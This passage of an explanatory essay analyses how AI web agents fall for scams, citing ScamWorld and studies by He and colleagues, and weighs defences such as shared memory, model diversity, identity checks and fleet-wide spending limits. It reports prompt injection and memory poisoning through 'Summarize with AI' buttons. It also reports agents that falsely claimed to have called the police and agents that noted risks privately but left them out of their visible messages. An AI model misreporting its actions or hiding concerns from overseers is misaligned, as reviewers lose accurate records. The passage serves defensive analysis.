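The web agents in *ScamWorld* also rarely looked for more information. Of the 492 that fell for a scam, 13 opened a page with terms, reviews or contact details. Wu and colleagues explicitly allowed two models to consult other websites, and neither did so in 100 attempts. An agent maker could require such checks instead of leaving them to the model.

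Agents also leave better records than human assistants, whose reasoning leaves no record at all, but a reviewer has to know which records to check. Some models in He and colleagues' tests falsely claimed to have called the police. In *ScamWorld*, agents often raised a concern in their private reasoning but left it out of the messages that accompanied their actions. Someone who read only those messages would have missed 164 of the 220 cases in which an agent saw a specific risk and went ahead.

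The main advantage of identical copies is that a developer can correct them all at once. In tests by He and colleagues, safety instructions reduced the success rate of scams against GPT-5.4 from 18.1% to 0.6%, a far larger reduction than training programmes for employees achieve. But a correction that works against one kind of attack may leave every copy open to another. When the attacker also injected commands into the conversation, the scams succeeded 45.0% of the time against the same agent with the same instructions.

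### What memory, variety and identity checks could change

If agents shared a memory, one agent's mistake could protect the rest. If the 9,700 copies in the worked example would have reached the hostile page evenly over ten days, and their maker blocked the page after the first day, only 970 would fall for it. That is still three times the number of people who would, and it depends on somebody noticing within a day. Memory can also be a target, as businesses showed when they planted recommendations in it through "Summarize with AI" buttons.

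Using different models would reduce the worst case but not the average. If the 10,000 agents were split evenly among five models with unrelated weaknesses, a page that worked on one model would fool about 1,940 agents. But real models share some weaknesses, since attacks often carry over from one to another. A company could also have a second model review large purchases. On 105 of the ScamWorld tasks, different models raised the same main concern and then made opposite decisions, so a second model's review would have stopped some of the payments.

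Identity checks would help most against impersonation. Wu and colleagues describe a fake Aldi shop that reached the top of Google's results through a paid advertisement. An agent that compared the site's address with the supermarket's real one would have had good reason to leave. A phone call is a weaker check, because the attacker's accomplices answered the phone in some of He and colleagues' tasks. Digitally signed messages are harder to fake. Identity checks would not affect the sale of purifier B, because its seller is not impersonating anyone.

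Attackers will probably be able to rehearse in private for as long as companies sell agents to the public, because they can buy the same agents. Makers can slow them down by watching for accounts that keep returning to the same suspicious page. Shared weaknesses will also remain wherever millions of people use one model, and spending limits designed for human staff don't account for them. With a limit of $200 per assistant, the human assistants in the worked example would lose about $60,000 in total and the agents $1.94 million. An agent's maker therefore needs a limit on all its agents together, such as an automatic pause when thousands of them suddenly start buying from the same unfamiliar seller.
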